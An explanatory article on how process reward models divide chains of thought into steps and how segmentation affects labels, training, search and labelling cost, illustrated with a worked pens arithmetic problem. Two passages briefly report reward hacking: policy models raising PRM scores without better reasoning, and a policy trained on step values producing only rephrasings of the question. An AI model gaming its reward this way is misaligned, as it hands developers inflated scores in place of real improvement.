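# Step segmentation in process reward models: what counts as a reasoning step and how it affects reward quality

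## How process reward models work and where the division into steps enters

A process reward model (PRM) scores a chain of reasoning one step at a time. A large language model writes the reasoning. It is a neural network that generates text token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. Such models tend to solve problems better when they write out intermediate work before the answer. Researchers call this work a chain of thought and the model that writes it the policy model, a term from reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses the next action. The PRM, usually a second language model, takes the problem and the chain of thought as input and returns a number for each step. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, describe PRMs as an important component of checking solutions, searching for them, correcting them and training the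 models that write them.

All of this requires first deciding what counts as one step. A chain of thought is a single run of text, and segmentation divides it into steps. A boundary is the position where one step ends and the next begins. A visible mark called a delimiter, such as a line break, often serves as the boundary.

A small problem shows how much room the decision leaves. A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens, gives away 15 pens and sells the rest at $2 each. How much money does it take in? Suppose the policy model writes five lines:

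1. First find the number of pens:
2. 12 × 8 = 96.
3. Remove the 15 given away:
4. 96 − 15 = 91.
5. 91 × 2 = 182, so the answer is $182.

Line 4 is wrong, since 96 − 15 is 81, and the right answer is $162. Splitting the solution at every line break gives five steps. Splitting it by idea gives three: counting the pens (lines 1–2), removing the gifts (lines 3–4) and working out the price (line 5). Leaving it whole gives one. The first-error position, or the index of the earliest wrong step, is then 4 of 5, 2 of 3 or 1 of 1, although the text and its mistake stay the same.

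### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution. A good ORM would give the pens solution a low score without showing where it went wrong. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Its solutions were already sequences of lines, and they treated each line as a step. Human annotators marked the first line that contained a major mistake.

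The ORM and PRM performed similarly. When each selected from 96 sampled solutions, the final answer was wrong in 14.8% of cases with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. Among selected solutions with a correct final answer, 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM still contained a wrong step, a difference far smaller than the disagreement between annotators.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI got a clearer result with harder mathematics and far more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human judgements of single steps in 75,000 solutions. Using the PRM to choose among sampled solutions, they solved 78.2% of a representative set of test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote over final answers. The two large reward models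 had different training sets, so these figures do not isolate the effect of process labels, but a smaller experiment on identical solutions also favoured the PRM. Lightman and colleagues attribute the PRM's advantage to its more precise labels, which show where a mistake is as well as that there is one.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" also treated each line as a step. The policy model was fine-tuned to start each step on a new line, which the paper says was done to make the steps easier to parse. In that sense, the step boundaries in PRM800K were a layout convention.

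### The division as part of the model

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, give a formal definition that puts the cut inside the PRM. Let Σ be the set of tokens and Σ∗ the set of all texts one can make from them. A PRM is a function

f : Σ∗ → (Σ∗ × ℝ)∗

which takes a text s and returns a list of pairs,

f(s) = ((s₁, r₁), (s₂, r₂), …, (sₙ, rₙ)).

The pieces s₁ to sₙ are consecutive and together make up s, and each rᵢ is the numerical reward for sᵢ. The function takes the uncut text as input and returns both the pieces and their rewards, so its output includes the number of pieces and where the boundaries fall. Two systems that share a scoring network but divide the text differently are therefore different PRMs. On the pens solution, for example, one might return five pairs and the other three. An ORM is the trivial case n = 1, where f(s) = ((s, r)).

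In practice, ORMs can also produce more than one score per solution. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes ORMs that output a probability at every token, with the same final-answer label as the target throughout. The ORM of Uesato and colleagues made a prediction after every step. Reading such a model's output at each line of the pens solution gives five rewards, which makes the model a PRM by Sullivan and Koller's definition. Lambert would reserve the name for models whose training loss uses step labels. Sullivan and Koller's output-based definition seems more useful for questions about segmentation, because the division into steps matters whenever someone reads more than one score, whatever labels were used in training.

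The definition also covers boundaries that no reader could find in the text alone. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of solutions to one problem and rewards each according to how far it beats the group's average. Sullivan and Koller prove that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with only outcome rewards is equivalent to training with a hidden PRM. Each step of this PRM is a stretch of text that several solutions share from the beginning, and its reward is the average outcome of those solutions.

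Suppose the group holds just two solutions, the faulty one above and another that matches it through "96 − 15 =" but then has 81 instead of 91 and reaches the right answer. The text they share forms one step with reward ½, and the rest of the faulty solution forms a second step with reward 0. The boundary falls in the middle of line 4, but would fall elsewhere with a different second solution.

*PDCR* (2026), a paper on reasoning about images, treats segmentation as a prerequisite for any process reward because rewards are assigned to steps. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping a model's reasoning early, reports that the literature has no consensus on what a step should be.

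### Training at the boundaries

Training usually starts from an existing language model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, replaced the part of a Qwen model that predicts the next token with two small layers that output a single number. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, kept the vocabulary and computed the score from the relative probability of the words "Yes" and "No". In both designs, the network processes the problem and the whole solution in one pass and could produce a score at any token, but the training loss uses only the scores at step boundaries.

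The procedure runs as follows. A script cuts each solution into steps and picks one token to stand for the end of each step. In the work of Lightman and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues this is the last token of the step itself. Li and colleagues insert a special marker after each step, and Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, insert a pair of markers. The script then attaches a label to that token, 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. (Some PRMs add a neutral label.) Every other token gets a placeholder value, −100 in common code, and the loss skips it. What remains is a cross-entropy loss, which Lambert writes as a sum over the steps:

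L = −∑ᵢ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is the label of step i and rᵢ is the PRM's predicted probability that the step is correct. If the PRM gives a wrong step a probability of 0.9, that step adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3, to the loss. If it gives the step a probability of 0.1, the step adds only about 0.1.

The labels come from people, from sampled continuations or from other models. Many datasets stop at the first wrong step because, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes, it becomes ambiguous what "correct" means after that. Line 5 of the pens solution is a case in point: it multiplies correctly, but it multiplies the wrong number. One can then compress all the labels of a solution into its first-error position, with T + 1 standing for a solution of T steps without error. The three cuts of the pens solution give these training signals:

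| Cut | First-error position | Labels up to the first error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lines | 4 of 5 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | −log r₁ − log r₂ − log r₃ − log(1 − r₄) |
| Three ideas | 2 of 3 | 1, 0 | −log r₁ − log(1 − r₂) |
| One whole | 1 of 1 | 0 | −log(1 − r₁) |

The score for a step depends only on the prefix, which is the problem plus all reasoning up to the end of that step. So r₄ in the first row and r₂ in the second are scores for the same prefix, which ends with line 4. Dividing the solution by ideas removes the scores at the ends of lines 1 and 3, which only introduce what comes next. Leaving the solution whole gives a single score, at the end of line 5.

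How a solution is divided into steps also changes the balance of the training data. A quarter of the labels in the first row are negative, as are half of those in the second and the only one in the third. When the loss is averaged over all labelled steps in a dataset, as in the standard objective that Gan and colleagues set out, a solution divided into more steps contributes more terms and so carries more weight.

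Common software leaves the division into steps to whoever prepares the data. Hugging Face's *PRM Trainer*, part of an open-source training library, takes a list of steps with one label each and puts a separator, by default a line break, after every step. Its documentation stresses that scoring must use the same separator as training. This is because the loss is computed only at the step boundaries in the training data, so there is no particular reason to trust the network's output at positions that don't look like those boundaries.

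### Choosing, searching and rewarding

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which developers generate step data, train a PRM, use it to improve a policy model and collect new data from the improved model. Segmentation comes up throughout this loop and serves a somewhat different purpose in each of the three main uses of a PRM.

The simplest use of a PRM is to choose among finished solutions. In best-of-N, the policy model writes N solutions to the same problem, and the one with the highest score is chosen. Because a PRM returns several scores per solution, they must be combined into one; Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities. The size of the gain depends a good deal on what the PRM is compared with. Li and colleagues report that choosing among 16 solutions with a standard PRM raised accuracy by an average of 7.75 points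 over a single attempt on four sets of mathematics problems. Majority voting is harder to beat than a single attempt. In their first trials, with eight solutions per problem, Zhang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 66.2% for majority voting and between 64.4% and 65.5% for three PRMs.

In search, the PRM scores unfinished solutions. In beam search, for example, the policy model writes several candidates for the next step, and the search keeps the few with the best scores and extends only those. The search can intervene at each step boundary, so it cannot intervene at all if the solution is left whole. If the pens solution is divided into lines or ideas, the search can drop the faulty attempt after line 4, before the policy model generates line 5.

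Deng and colleagues apply a related method to complete solutions. They find the lowest-scoring step, keep everything before it and have the policy model rewrite the rest. If the PRM correctly identifies the faulty step, dividing by lines keeps lines 1 to 3, dividing by ideas keeps lines 1 and 2, and treating the whole solution as one step keeps nothing. Intervening more often does not always help. When Uesato and colleagues chose after every step instead of among full solutions, the final-answer error rose by 1 to 2 points.

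The third use is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy model so that text with a high reward becomes more likely. An outcome reward treats every token of the pens solution as a failure, including those in the three correct lines. Gan and colleagues point to a worse case in GRPO, where if every solution in a group is wrong, their rewards all equal the group's average and the policy model learns nothing from the problem. Step rewards can still distinguish the correct lines from the faulty one. How finely they do so depends on how the solution is divided into steps, since under the three-idea division line 3 shares the low reward of line 4.

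Uesato and colleagues treated each step as a single action. Their policy model wrote 96 candidates for the next line, the PRM selected one, and this repeated until an answer appeared or the solution reached 15 steps. They then fine-tuned the policy model on the resulting solutions.

Sullivan and Koller write that learned PRMs have seen limited use in reinforcement learning because step labels are expensive and because the policy model can learn to raise its score without reasoning any better. Recent results are more encouraging. Gan and colleagues tested one PRM in all three roles, and it beat an established PRM from the Qwen team by an average of 5.6% in beam search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) covers training without an answer key on medical exam questions. Training towards the majority answer gave an average accuracy of 0.672. Having a PRM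 choose the target answer raised this to 0.709, and using the PRM's scores directly as the reward raised it to 0.724.

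## What a step label means and how the cut changes it

The meaning of the label at a boundary depends on where the label came from. If an annotator puts a 0 after line 4 of the pens solution, it means that 96 − 15 is not 91. A 0 from a script that samples continuations means that some model tried several times to finish the solution from line 4 and never reached $162. The loss function treats the two labels alike, but moving the boundary affects them quite differently.

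### Four jobs for one piece of text

A step can be a claim that someone judges, a decision that the policy model could have made differently, a unit of credit or blame, and a unit of work for whoever supplies the labels. A PRM normally uses the same division of the text for all four purposes, though it may not suit them all.

A step that will be judged should contain one complete assertion, because a shorter piece may have no truth value and a longer one can mix true and false claims. Line 5 of the pens solution already mixes them. It contains a correct multiplication (91 × 2 = 182) and a wrong answer ($182), and a single label has to cover both. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) takes the idea of a complete assertion much further, with each step consisting of supporting facts, the rule that applies to them and the conclusion.

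Decisions fall in different places from the ends of claims. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) describes reasoning in reinforcement learning terms, with the prefix as the current state and the next step as the action. Its beam search samples three candidate steps from each prefix, which is useful only where the candidates can differ. In the pens solution, they can differ before line 1, where the policy model could have started with the price of a box, and in the middle of line 4, right after "96 − 15 =", where it could have written 81. A cut in the middle of line 4 is good for comparing alternatives, but it leaves the claim unfinished.

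A unit of credit should have a measurable effect on the outcome. Lines 1 and 3 hardly change the chance of a right answer, so for this purpose they could be merged with the lines that follow them. But a step that is too long can hide a gain and a loss that cancel out. Fewer steps take less work to label. Zheng and colleagues report averages of 7.1 labelled steps per solution in ProcessBench and 13.4 in PRMBench, two collections for testing PRMs.

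### Cases that resist a label

The lead-in "First find the number of pens:" makes no claim to judge as right or wrong. Joining it to line 2 solves that problem. But the lead-in does announce a plan, and a boundary right after it would let a search drop a bad plan before the policy model carries it out. Such lines arguably shouldn't be penalized either, because, as Setlur and colleagues point out, a model may need to write trivial or repetitive steps on its way to the right answer.

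An error can also spread over two steps. Suppose another solution correctly works out that all 96 pens would sell for $192, and then continues:

- Now take off the 15 given away:
- 192 − 15 = 177, so the answer is $177.

The mistake is subtracting a number of pens from an amount in dollars. The first of these lines is fine if it means the price of 15 pens, since 192 − 30 gives the right answer, and the arithmetic in the second line is correct. Two careful annotators could therefore place the first error on different lines. If the two lines form one step, the annotators would agree that the error is in that step, but merging the lines removes the boundary at the last point where the policy model could still have reached the right answer.

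A solution can also omit steps, for example by going straight from the question to "The shop sells 81 pens" without showing the multiplication and subtraction. However the text is divided, the missing work has no step of its own to label, so any penalty for the gap has to fall on the step after it. Whether a gap deserves a penalty depends on its size. Under the rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers subjects beyond mathematics, a reader must be able to verify a good step from common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference. A step that takes extensive effort to check counts as bad, so even a true statement can be labelled bad if too much work is missing before it.

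Line 5 of the pens solution reasons correctly from the wrong number in line 4, and published conventions differ on how to label such a step. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision*, the label depends on whether the step is valid given its prefix, which, read literally, would make the multiplication in line 5 correct. *AutoPRM* (2024) marks every step after the first significant error as incorrect, including line 5. Its definition of a significant error, taken from Uesato and colleagues, covers both a step's content and its consequences. A step counts as an error if its reasoning is incorrect, or if nobody could reach the right solution any more without revising it.

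### Human labels in PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues had annotators label each step positive, neutral or negative. A step is neutral if it is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and if anyone can easily verify its computations. It is positive if it also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative. These definitions settle two of the hard cases. A lead-in that makes no progress of its own is neutral. For example, one solution in the released data opens by restating the task and then proposes to factor both numbers, and its annotator marked both sentences neutral. Omitting a step is harmless if the reader can easily fill it in.

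The neutral label also covers steps that are subtly misleading, or technically valid but poor suggestions. "Now take off the 15 given away" could qualify. Lightman and colleagues wanted to wait until test time to decide whether to count neutral steps as good or bad. The best results came from counting them as good and multiplying the step scores. A PRM used this way treats a lead-in as another correct step.

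The annotators saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one method. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. That threshold allows considerable disagreement about labels, even when the step boundaries are already fixed.

At first, annotators rated several alternatives for each next step. The solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one, and if all the alternatives were negative, the annotators could write their own. Many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made almost no progress, as one would expect if a step can be a good claim and still earn no credit. This format produced only about 5% of the data. For the rest, the policy model wrote whole solutions in advance and the annotators stopped at the first negative step.

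Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for labeling steps only up to the first mistake. It keeps the comparison with outcome labels simple, because the only extra information a PRM gets about a wrong solution is the location of the first mistake. It also keeps the labeling effort similar, because when the answer isn't easy to check, a person has to find the first mistake anyway to know that the solution is wrong.

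"Let's Verify Step by Step" favoured showing labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but scored well with its current PRM. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions in the full dataset reach the correct answer, while 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. The percentage of correct steps depends partly on the line breaks, because splitting the text before an error into more lines adds only positive labels.

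### Judgements by a language model

A language model can label steps by the same criterion as the annotators for much less money. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen used a 72-billion-parameter model to check each step in 860,000 solutions. Like human labeling, this method assumes that a step has content to judge and that the judge can tell from the prefix whether the content is right.

That assumption is safer for some steps than for others. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses the model QwQ-32B to label the steps of models that search for documents before they answer. The researchers checked 50 of these solutions by hand and agreed with 84% of the step labels. They also compared the labels with those of a stronger model using Cohen's κ, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Agreement was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, 0.52 for steps that run a search, and 0.12 for intermediate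 reasoning. To label a reasoning step, the judge had to decide whether it provided new useful information, which *PRO-Step* calls inherently subjective. Reasoning steps made up only 10% of the comparison, so the 0.12 figure is not very precise, but it concerns the kind of text that mathematical PRMs mostly score.

A step's label depends heavily on how the labeling question is worded. *VersaPRM* accepts a step that takes a sensible approach even if the approach turns out to lead in the wrong direction, whereas someone who judged steps by their results would mark it down. *VersaPRM* also lets a good step correct an earlier mistake.

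### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, judged steps by their results and dispensed with the judge. They cut a solution at a boundary, had a model called the completer finish it several times, and compared each final answer with the known one. Each of these completions is a rollout. The quality of a step, by their definition, is its potential to lead to the correct answer. If N rollouts give the answers a₁ to a_N and the correct answer is a*, there are two ways to turn them into a label y:

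- any rollout succeeds: y = 1 if at least one aⱼ equals a*, and otherwise y = 0;
- average success: y = (number of aⱼ equal to a*) / N.

The second rule estimates the prefix's value, the probability that the model reaches a correct answer from there. If one rollout in eight succeeds, the first rule gives a label of 1 and the second gives 0.125. Wang and colleagues ran eight rollouts per step on about 440,000 solutions for their main dataset and used the first rule, which fits more easily into ordinary language-model training.

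The values below are invented to illustrate the pens solution. They assume that the completer solves the problem 80% of the time when given no solution steps, and that it occasionally corrects the bad subtraction.

| Line | Label by PRM800K's rules | Value after the line | Chance that any of 8 rollouts succeeds | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First find the number of pens: | neutral | 0.8 | almost 1 | 0 |
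| 2. 12 × 8 = 96. | positive | 0.9 | almost 1 | +0.1 |
| 3. Remove the 15 given away: | neutral | 0.9 | almost 1 | 0 |
| 4. 96 − 15 = 91. | negative | 0.1 | 0.57 | −0.8 |
| 5. 91 × 2 = 182, so the answer is $182. | none | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

A rollout label measures the whole prefix, including the problem, but a dataset assigns the result to the last step. Line 1 contributes almost nothing to the value of 0.8 that follows it, because the completer succeeds just as often without it. Line 3 has a high value because line 2 was right, and line 5 would have a value near zero even if it contained only its correct multiplication.

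A step label also depends on the completer. Wang and colleagues compared completers trained on different data and found that labels were markedly worse when the training data left out the test questions. They infer that a completer should have learned the questions beforehand. The same step can therefore get a different label from a completer that already knows the problem.

The "any rollout succeeds" rule also becomes more likely to label a wrong step positive as the number of rollouts, N, grows. A prefix with value v gets a positive label with probability 1 − (1 − v)^N. After line 4, where v is 0.1, this is 34% with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. With eight rollouts, the rule therefore misses the error in line 4 more often than not and places the first error at line 5. Such false positives may explain a result from Wang and colleagues, who suspected them too. They labelled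 160 steps by hand and found that the rule agreed with their labels 86% of the time with four rollouts, but less often with more. The average-success labels moved closer to the human ones as rollouts increased, though PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

On hard problems the rule makes the opposite error, giving correct steps a 0, and cutting a solution into more steps makes at least one such error more likely. Suppose a solution is correct, but the completer succeeds only 20% of the time from any point before the answer. At each step boundary before the answer, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, and the correct step gets a 0. If the solution has three such boundaries, the chance of at least one false 0 is 42%. If the same text is cut to have twelve, the chance is 89%. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen drop every step after the first 0,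 so a single false 0 also removes the rest of the solution from their training data.

Other rules lie between the two. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, derive a label that equals (1/η) ln(1 − v + v·e^η) when answers are scored as right or wrong, where η is a positive number that they choose. As η approaches zero the label approaches v, and as η grows it approaches 1 for any prefix with some chance of success. A prefix with value 0.1 gets about 0.25 when η is 2 and 0.77 when η is 10, the two settings in their main experiments. Choosing among solutions with the resulting PRM improved accuracy by about 1% on GSM8K and 2 to 3% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The label is still a function of the prefix's value, so it still depends on everything that came before the step.

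### Two kinds of label compared

These results fit the distinction that Zhang and colleagues at Qwen draw between PRMs and value models. A PRM judges whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts future success. By their definitions, a PRM trained on rollouts is a value model.

They labelled the same 860,000 solutions with a judge and with rollouts, then trained a PRM on each set of labels. ProcessBench tests whether a PRM can find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one, and its F1 score balances accuracy on solutions with and without errors. The average F1 was 46.5 with judge labels and 40.1 with rollout labels. A PRM trained on the human-labelled PRM800K reached 56.5, but that dataset also contains different solutions, so its higher score may not come from the human labels alone. The order reversed when the same PRMs chose among eight solutions, with accuracy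 of 65.9% for rollout labels, 65.3% for judge labels and 64.9% for PRM800K. The margins are small, but this order makes sense because rollout labels are based on whether a step leads to the correct answer.

Rollout labels and judge labels can differ widely in meaning, as scores on olympiad problems show. The PRM trained on rollout labels accepted only 41.3% of the correct solutions, while the one trained on judge labels accepted 97.1%. False zeros on hard problems would lower the acceptance rate in this way, though nobody tested that explanation here. They can't fully explain the result, because a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's own rollout labels accepted 93.8% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 7.4% of the faulty ones.

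Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the rollouts agreed on the position of the error, about 40% of the total. The two methods disagreed on the rest even though both used the same steps, cut at blank lines. Training on the 40% did about as well on ProcessBench as training on all the judge labels.

### Labels based on change in value

If a value belongs to the prefix, an obvious way to isolate the step is to subtract the value before it. This is what Setlur and colleagues propose. Writing Vᵢ for the value after step i, and V₀ for the value of the bare problem, the label for step i is

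Aᵢ = Vᵢ − Vᵢ₋₁.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the advantage. In the pens table, line 4 gets nearly all the blame, and both lead-ins have an advantage of zero.

Setlur and colleagues make their case with an example of a beam search that keeps two prefixes. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a promising prefix, while another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. Ranking by value keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one, because the first still has the higher value after the step. Their own search ranks steps by the sum of the value and the weighted change in value.

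Their second argument concerns steps that make no progress. A strong model can solve a problem just as well after a restatement of the question as before it, so the restatement gets a high value even though the change in value is about zero. When they used step values as rewards in reinforcement learning, the policy model ended up producing only rephrasings of the question.

The subtraction requires choosing whose chance of success to measure. Using the policy model's own chance adds nothing to outcome rewards in reinforcement learning, because the standard algorithm already computes that change. The change is also close to zero at every step for a very strong model, which succeeds from almost any point, and for a very weak one, which almost always fails. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a separate model of moderate strength, which they call the prover. For search, their best prover was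 the policy model given four attempts per rollout. Their search was more than 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among complete solutions, and in reinforcement learning the gain over an ORM was about 7%.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) tested this separately in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*. They labelled the same 80,000 solutions twice, once with plain average success and once with Setlur and colleagues' combination of value and change. The average F1 on ProcessBench was 27.7 with the first label and 36.6 with the second. Both PRMs used the same steps, so the improvement came only from what the label meant.

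Changes in value have one property that values lack. Over a whole solution they telescope, meaning that everything in the middle cancels:

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀.

The total credit for the pens solution is −0.8 whether we split it into five lines, split it into three ideas or treat it as a single step, because moving a boundary only moves credit between neighbouring steps.

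This stops being true once a threshold turns the changes into yes-or-no labels. Suppose a step counts as good if it keeps at least 80% of the value before it. A step that takes the value from 0.6 to 0.4 keeps 67% and fails. If the same step is cut into four parts that each lose 0.05, every part keeps at least 88% and passes, so the loss disappears from the labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a similar relative threshold, except that the first step, and any step after a prefix with no successful rollouts, must have a value of at least 0.5, presumably because there is no earlier score to compare it with. The position of the first boundary therefore determines how much text falls under this exception. The labels seem reasonable, since human checkers corrected 46 of 450, or about 10%.

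### Why small steps are hard to measure

Even without a threshold, dividing a step makes its label less reliable. Each value v is estimated from K rollouts with a standard error of √(v(1 − v)/K), and the errors at the two ends of a step combine.

Suppose we now use 16 rollouts at each boundary to measure the earlier step that lowers the value from 0.6 to 0.4. Each value estimate has a standard error of √(0.24/16), or about 0.12. The standard error of the difference is √(0.015 + 0.015), or about 0.17. The true change is −0.2, so the measurement is rough but usable. By a normal approximation, it has the wrong sign about 12% of the time.

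If we cut the same text into four parts, with true values of 0.6, 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4 at the five boundaries, each part changes the value by −0.05. The standard error of each measured change is still about 0.17, because it depends on the number of rollouts and hardly at all on the size of the step. Each part therefore has about a 39% chance of looking helpful when it is harmful. The four measured changes still add up to the measured change of the original step, with the same standard error of 0.17 for the total. The errors at the inner boundaries cancel because an estimate that is too high at one of them makes the part before it look too good and the part after it look too bad by the same amount. This does little to help a PRM that has to learn from each part separately.

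Measuring a change of 0.05 with the same relative precision as a change of 0.2 takes 16 times as many rollouts per boundary, or 256 instead of 16. The total rises from 32 rollouts for the uncut step, which has two boundaries, to 1,280 for the four parts, which have five.

The example assumes that the loss spreads evenly, which is the worst case for fine division. If the whole drop of 0.2 happened in one of the four parts, it would be as clear in that part as it was in the uncut step, and the label would locate it more precisely. The pens solution is similar, since almost all of the change happens in line 4. Ideally, there would be a boundary on either side of each large change and none elsewhere, but finding the large changes already requires rollouts.

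A PRM also learns from many examples, which averages out some of the noise. Setlur and colleagues tested how to divide a given budget between sampling more solutions and running more rollouts per prefix. They did better with more solutions and few rollouts each when the budget was small, while extra rollouts per prefix helped more when it was large.

### What each boundary costs

The number of rollouts for a solution is the number of steps times the rollouts per step. With 16 rollouts per step, an average-length solution would need about 114 rollouts in ProcessBench and about 214 in PRMBench. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used 16 rollouts per step and produced about 1.5 million step labels with each of two completers, which implies about 24 million rollouts per completer.

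The bill in tokens grows at much the same rate. A rollout from boundary i has to write the rest of the solution. If a solution has L tokens in n equal steps, and the completions are about as long as the text they replace, K rollouts per boundary produce

K × L × (n − 1) / 2

tokens. Going from 5 steps to 10 raises this by a factor of 2.25. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of giving rollouts to only some of the steps. On a sample of 10,000 solutions, rollouts for all steps took 90.9 million tokens, and rollouts for 16.6% of the steps took 16.4 million.

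Looking only for the first error takes fewer rollouts than testing every step boundary. Zheng and colleagues describe OmegaPRM, a method from 2024, as a divide-and-conquer search for that error. It uses binary search. Suppose a 16-step solution has a wrong final answer. The script runs rollouts from the end of step 8. If any succeeds, it assumes the first error comes later and tries step 12. If none does, it assumes the error is in the first half and tries step 4. Four such tests narrow 16 possible positions to one. With eight rollouts per test, this takes 32 rollouts, compared with 128 for testing every boundary. For a 64-step solution, the figures are 48 and 512.

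With binary search, doubling the number of steps adds only one more test. But the search assumes that rollouts sometimes succeed from every prefix before the first error and never from any prefix after it. The second half of this assumption fails at line 4 of the pens solution whenever a completer notices the mistake, and it routinely fails for solutions that retract their own errors. On a hard problem, eight failures in a row from a correct prefix send the search into the wrong half of the remaining steps, and it never returns to the other half. A script that tested every boundary might detect a success after the supposed error. Binary search also doesn't measure how much the success rate changes from step to step, so it suits labels that mark the first error better than labels based on progress.

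### Whether a principled definition exists

Zheng and colleagues argue in an appendix to their survey that the field "currently lacks a principled method" for deciding where a logical thought begins and ends. They write that most systems cut at line breaks or other fixed marks, which often conflict with the natural flow of the reasoning. Scoring too often adds noise and breaks up the syntax, while scoring too rarely loses the detailed feedback PRMs are meant to provide. They consider the problem especially acute in program code, which has a nested structure. As a result, they say, PRMs penalise valid partial steps merely because the cut came at an awkward point.

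This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it applies to some labels more than others. The complaint about awkward cuts is convincing for labels from a judge, human or otherwise, who cannot say whether "96 − 15 =" is correct. It is less convincing for rollouts, because a prefix that ends mid-line still has a value and the completer can continue from it. The complaint about noise is more convincing for rollouts, because dividing a step finely weakens the measured changes in value, as the arithmetic above shows. A judge may well find a short claim easier to check than a long one.

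The survey's proposed remedies include special tokens that a model learns to use to mark its own units of reasoning, and PRMs that score several levels of detail at once. Scoring several levels seems to address the difficulty more directly, because even a method that located every thought perfectly would put no boundary inside "96 − 15 = 91", where the policy model made its decisive choice.

Lee and colleagues' CPMI-Merge merges two sources of step labels, not the steps themselves. Their basic method scores a step without rollouts, by how much the step raises a model's probability of the correct answer compared with its effect on several wrong answers. These scores are noisy at the beginning of a solution, so CPMI-Merge uses rollouts for the first step and probabilities for the rest. It scored 36.8 on ProcessBench, against 34.6 for the basic method, and used about a fifth as many tokens as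 rollouts throughout would. Both versions use the same steps, and Lee and colleagues do not compare different ways of dividing the text, so the result is not evidence about how the division affects labels.

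## Cutting at line breaks, sentence ends and fixed lengths

Most systems make no attempt to find where a thought ends. A script looks for a mark in the text, or counts tokens, and cuts there. On the five lines of the pens solution the common rules already disagree:

| Rule | Where the script cuts | Steps | First-error position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line break | after every line | 5 | 4 of 5 |
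| Blank line | at every empty line | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Sentence end | after a full stop followed by a space or line break | 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Written markers | before "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Token budget | at the first line break after about 350 tokens | 1 | 1 of 1 |

The sentence rule happens to match the division by ideas, because both lead-ins end in a colon and so stay attached to their calculations. The blank-line rule leaves the whole solution as one step, which turns the PRM into an ORM. If the policy model had separated its lines with blank lines, the same rule would have given five steps.

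Rules that cut at sentence ends need small adjustments, because cutting at every full stop would also split $2.50 in two. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, start a new step at a line break or at a full stop followed by a space, and merge any fragment shorter than five tokens into the step before it. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) trains its PRM on solutions to synthetic arithmetic problems, cut at every full stop and semicolon. A parser finds the first mistake in a solution, and every segment from there on gets a negative label.

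To split a solution at written markers, a developer prompts or fine-tunes the policy model to number its steps, and a script searches for the numbers. Sullivan and Koller point out that the PRM can then score each numbered step directly. *PRPO* (2026), which uses a PRM in reinforcement learning, argues that this rule generalises poorly to models that never learned to mark every step. The script therefore needs a fallback, such as splitting at blank lines, and two solutions to the same problem may be split by different rules.

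### How blank lines became the default

The convention of cutting at line breaks goes back to PRM800K, where each line is a step. Lightman and colleagues showed their base model a few examples of this format and had it solve training problems the same way. They then fine-tuned the model for one epoch on the solutions that reached a correct answer, aiming to teach it the format but no new skills. The resulting model wrote all the solutions in PRM800K, so the data was designed to be split at line breaks. In one labelled solution, "Let's call the numerator x." and "So the denominator is 3x-7." are consecutive steps. Each line of that solution is one sentence, so cutting at sentence ends would have produced the same steps.

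Later work mostly still cuts at line breaks but no longer trains models to write them, because newer models do so without being asked. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cuts at blank lines because reasoning models "appear to natively generate these tokens". Lambert places a PRM's labels at the token for a double line break or at another special token. According to *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the vast majority of published work cuts at blank lines.

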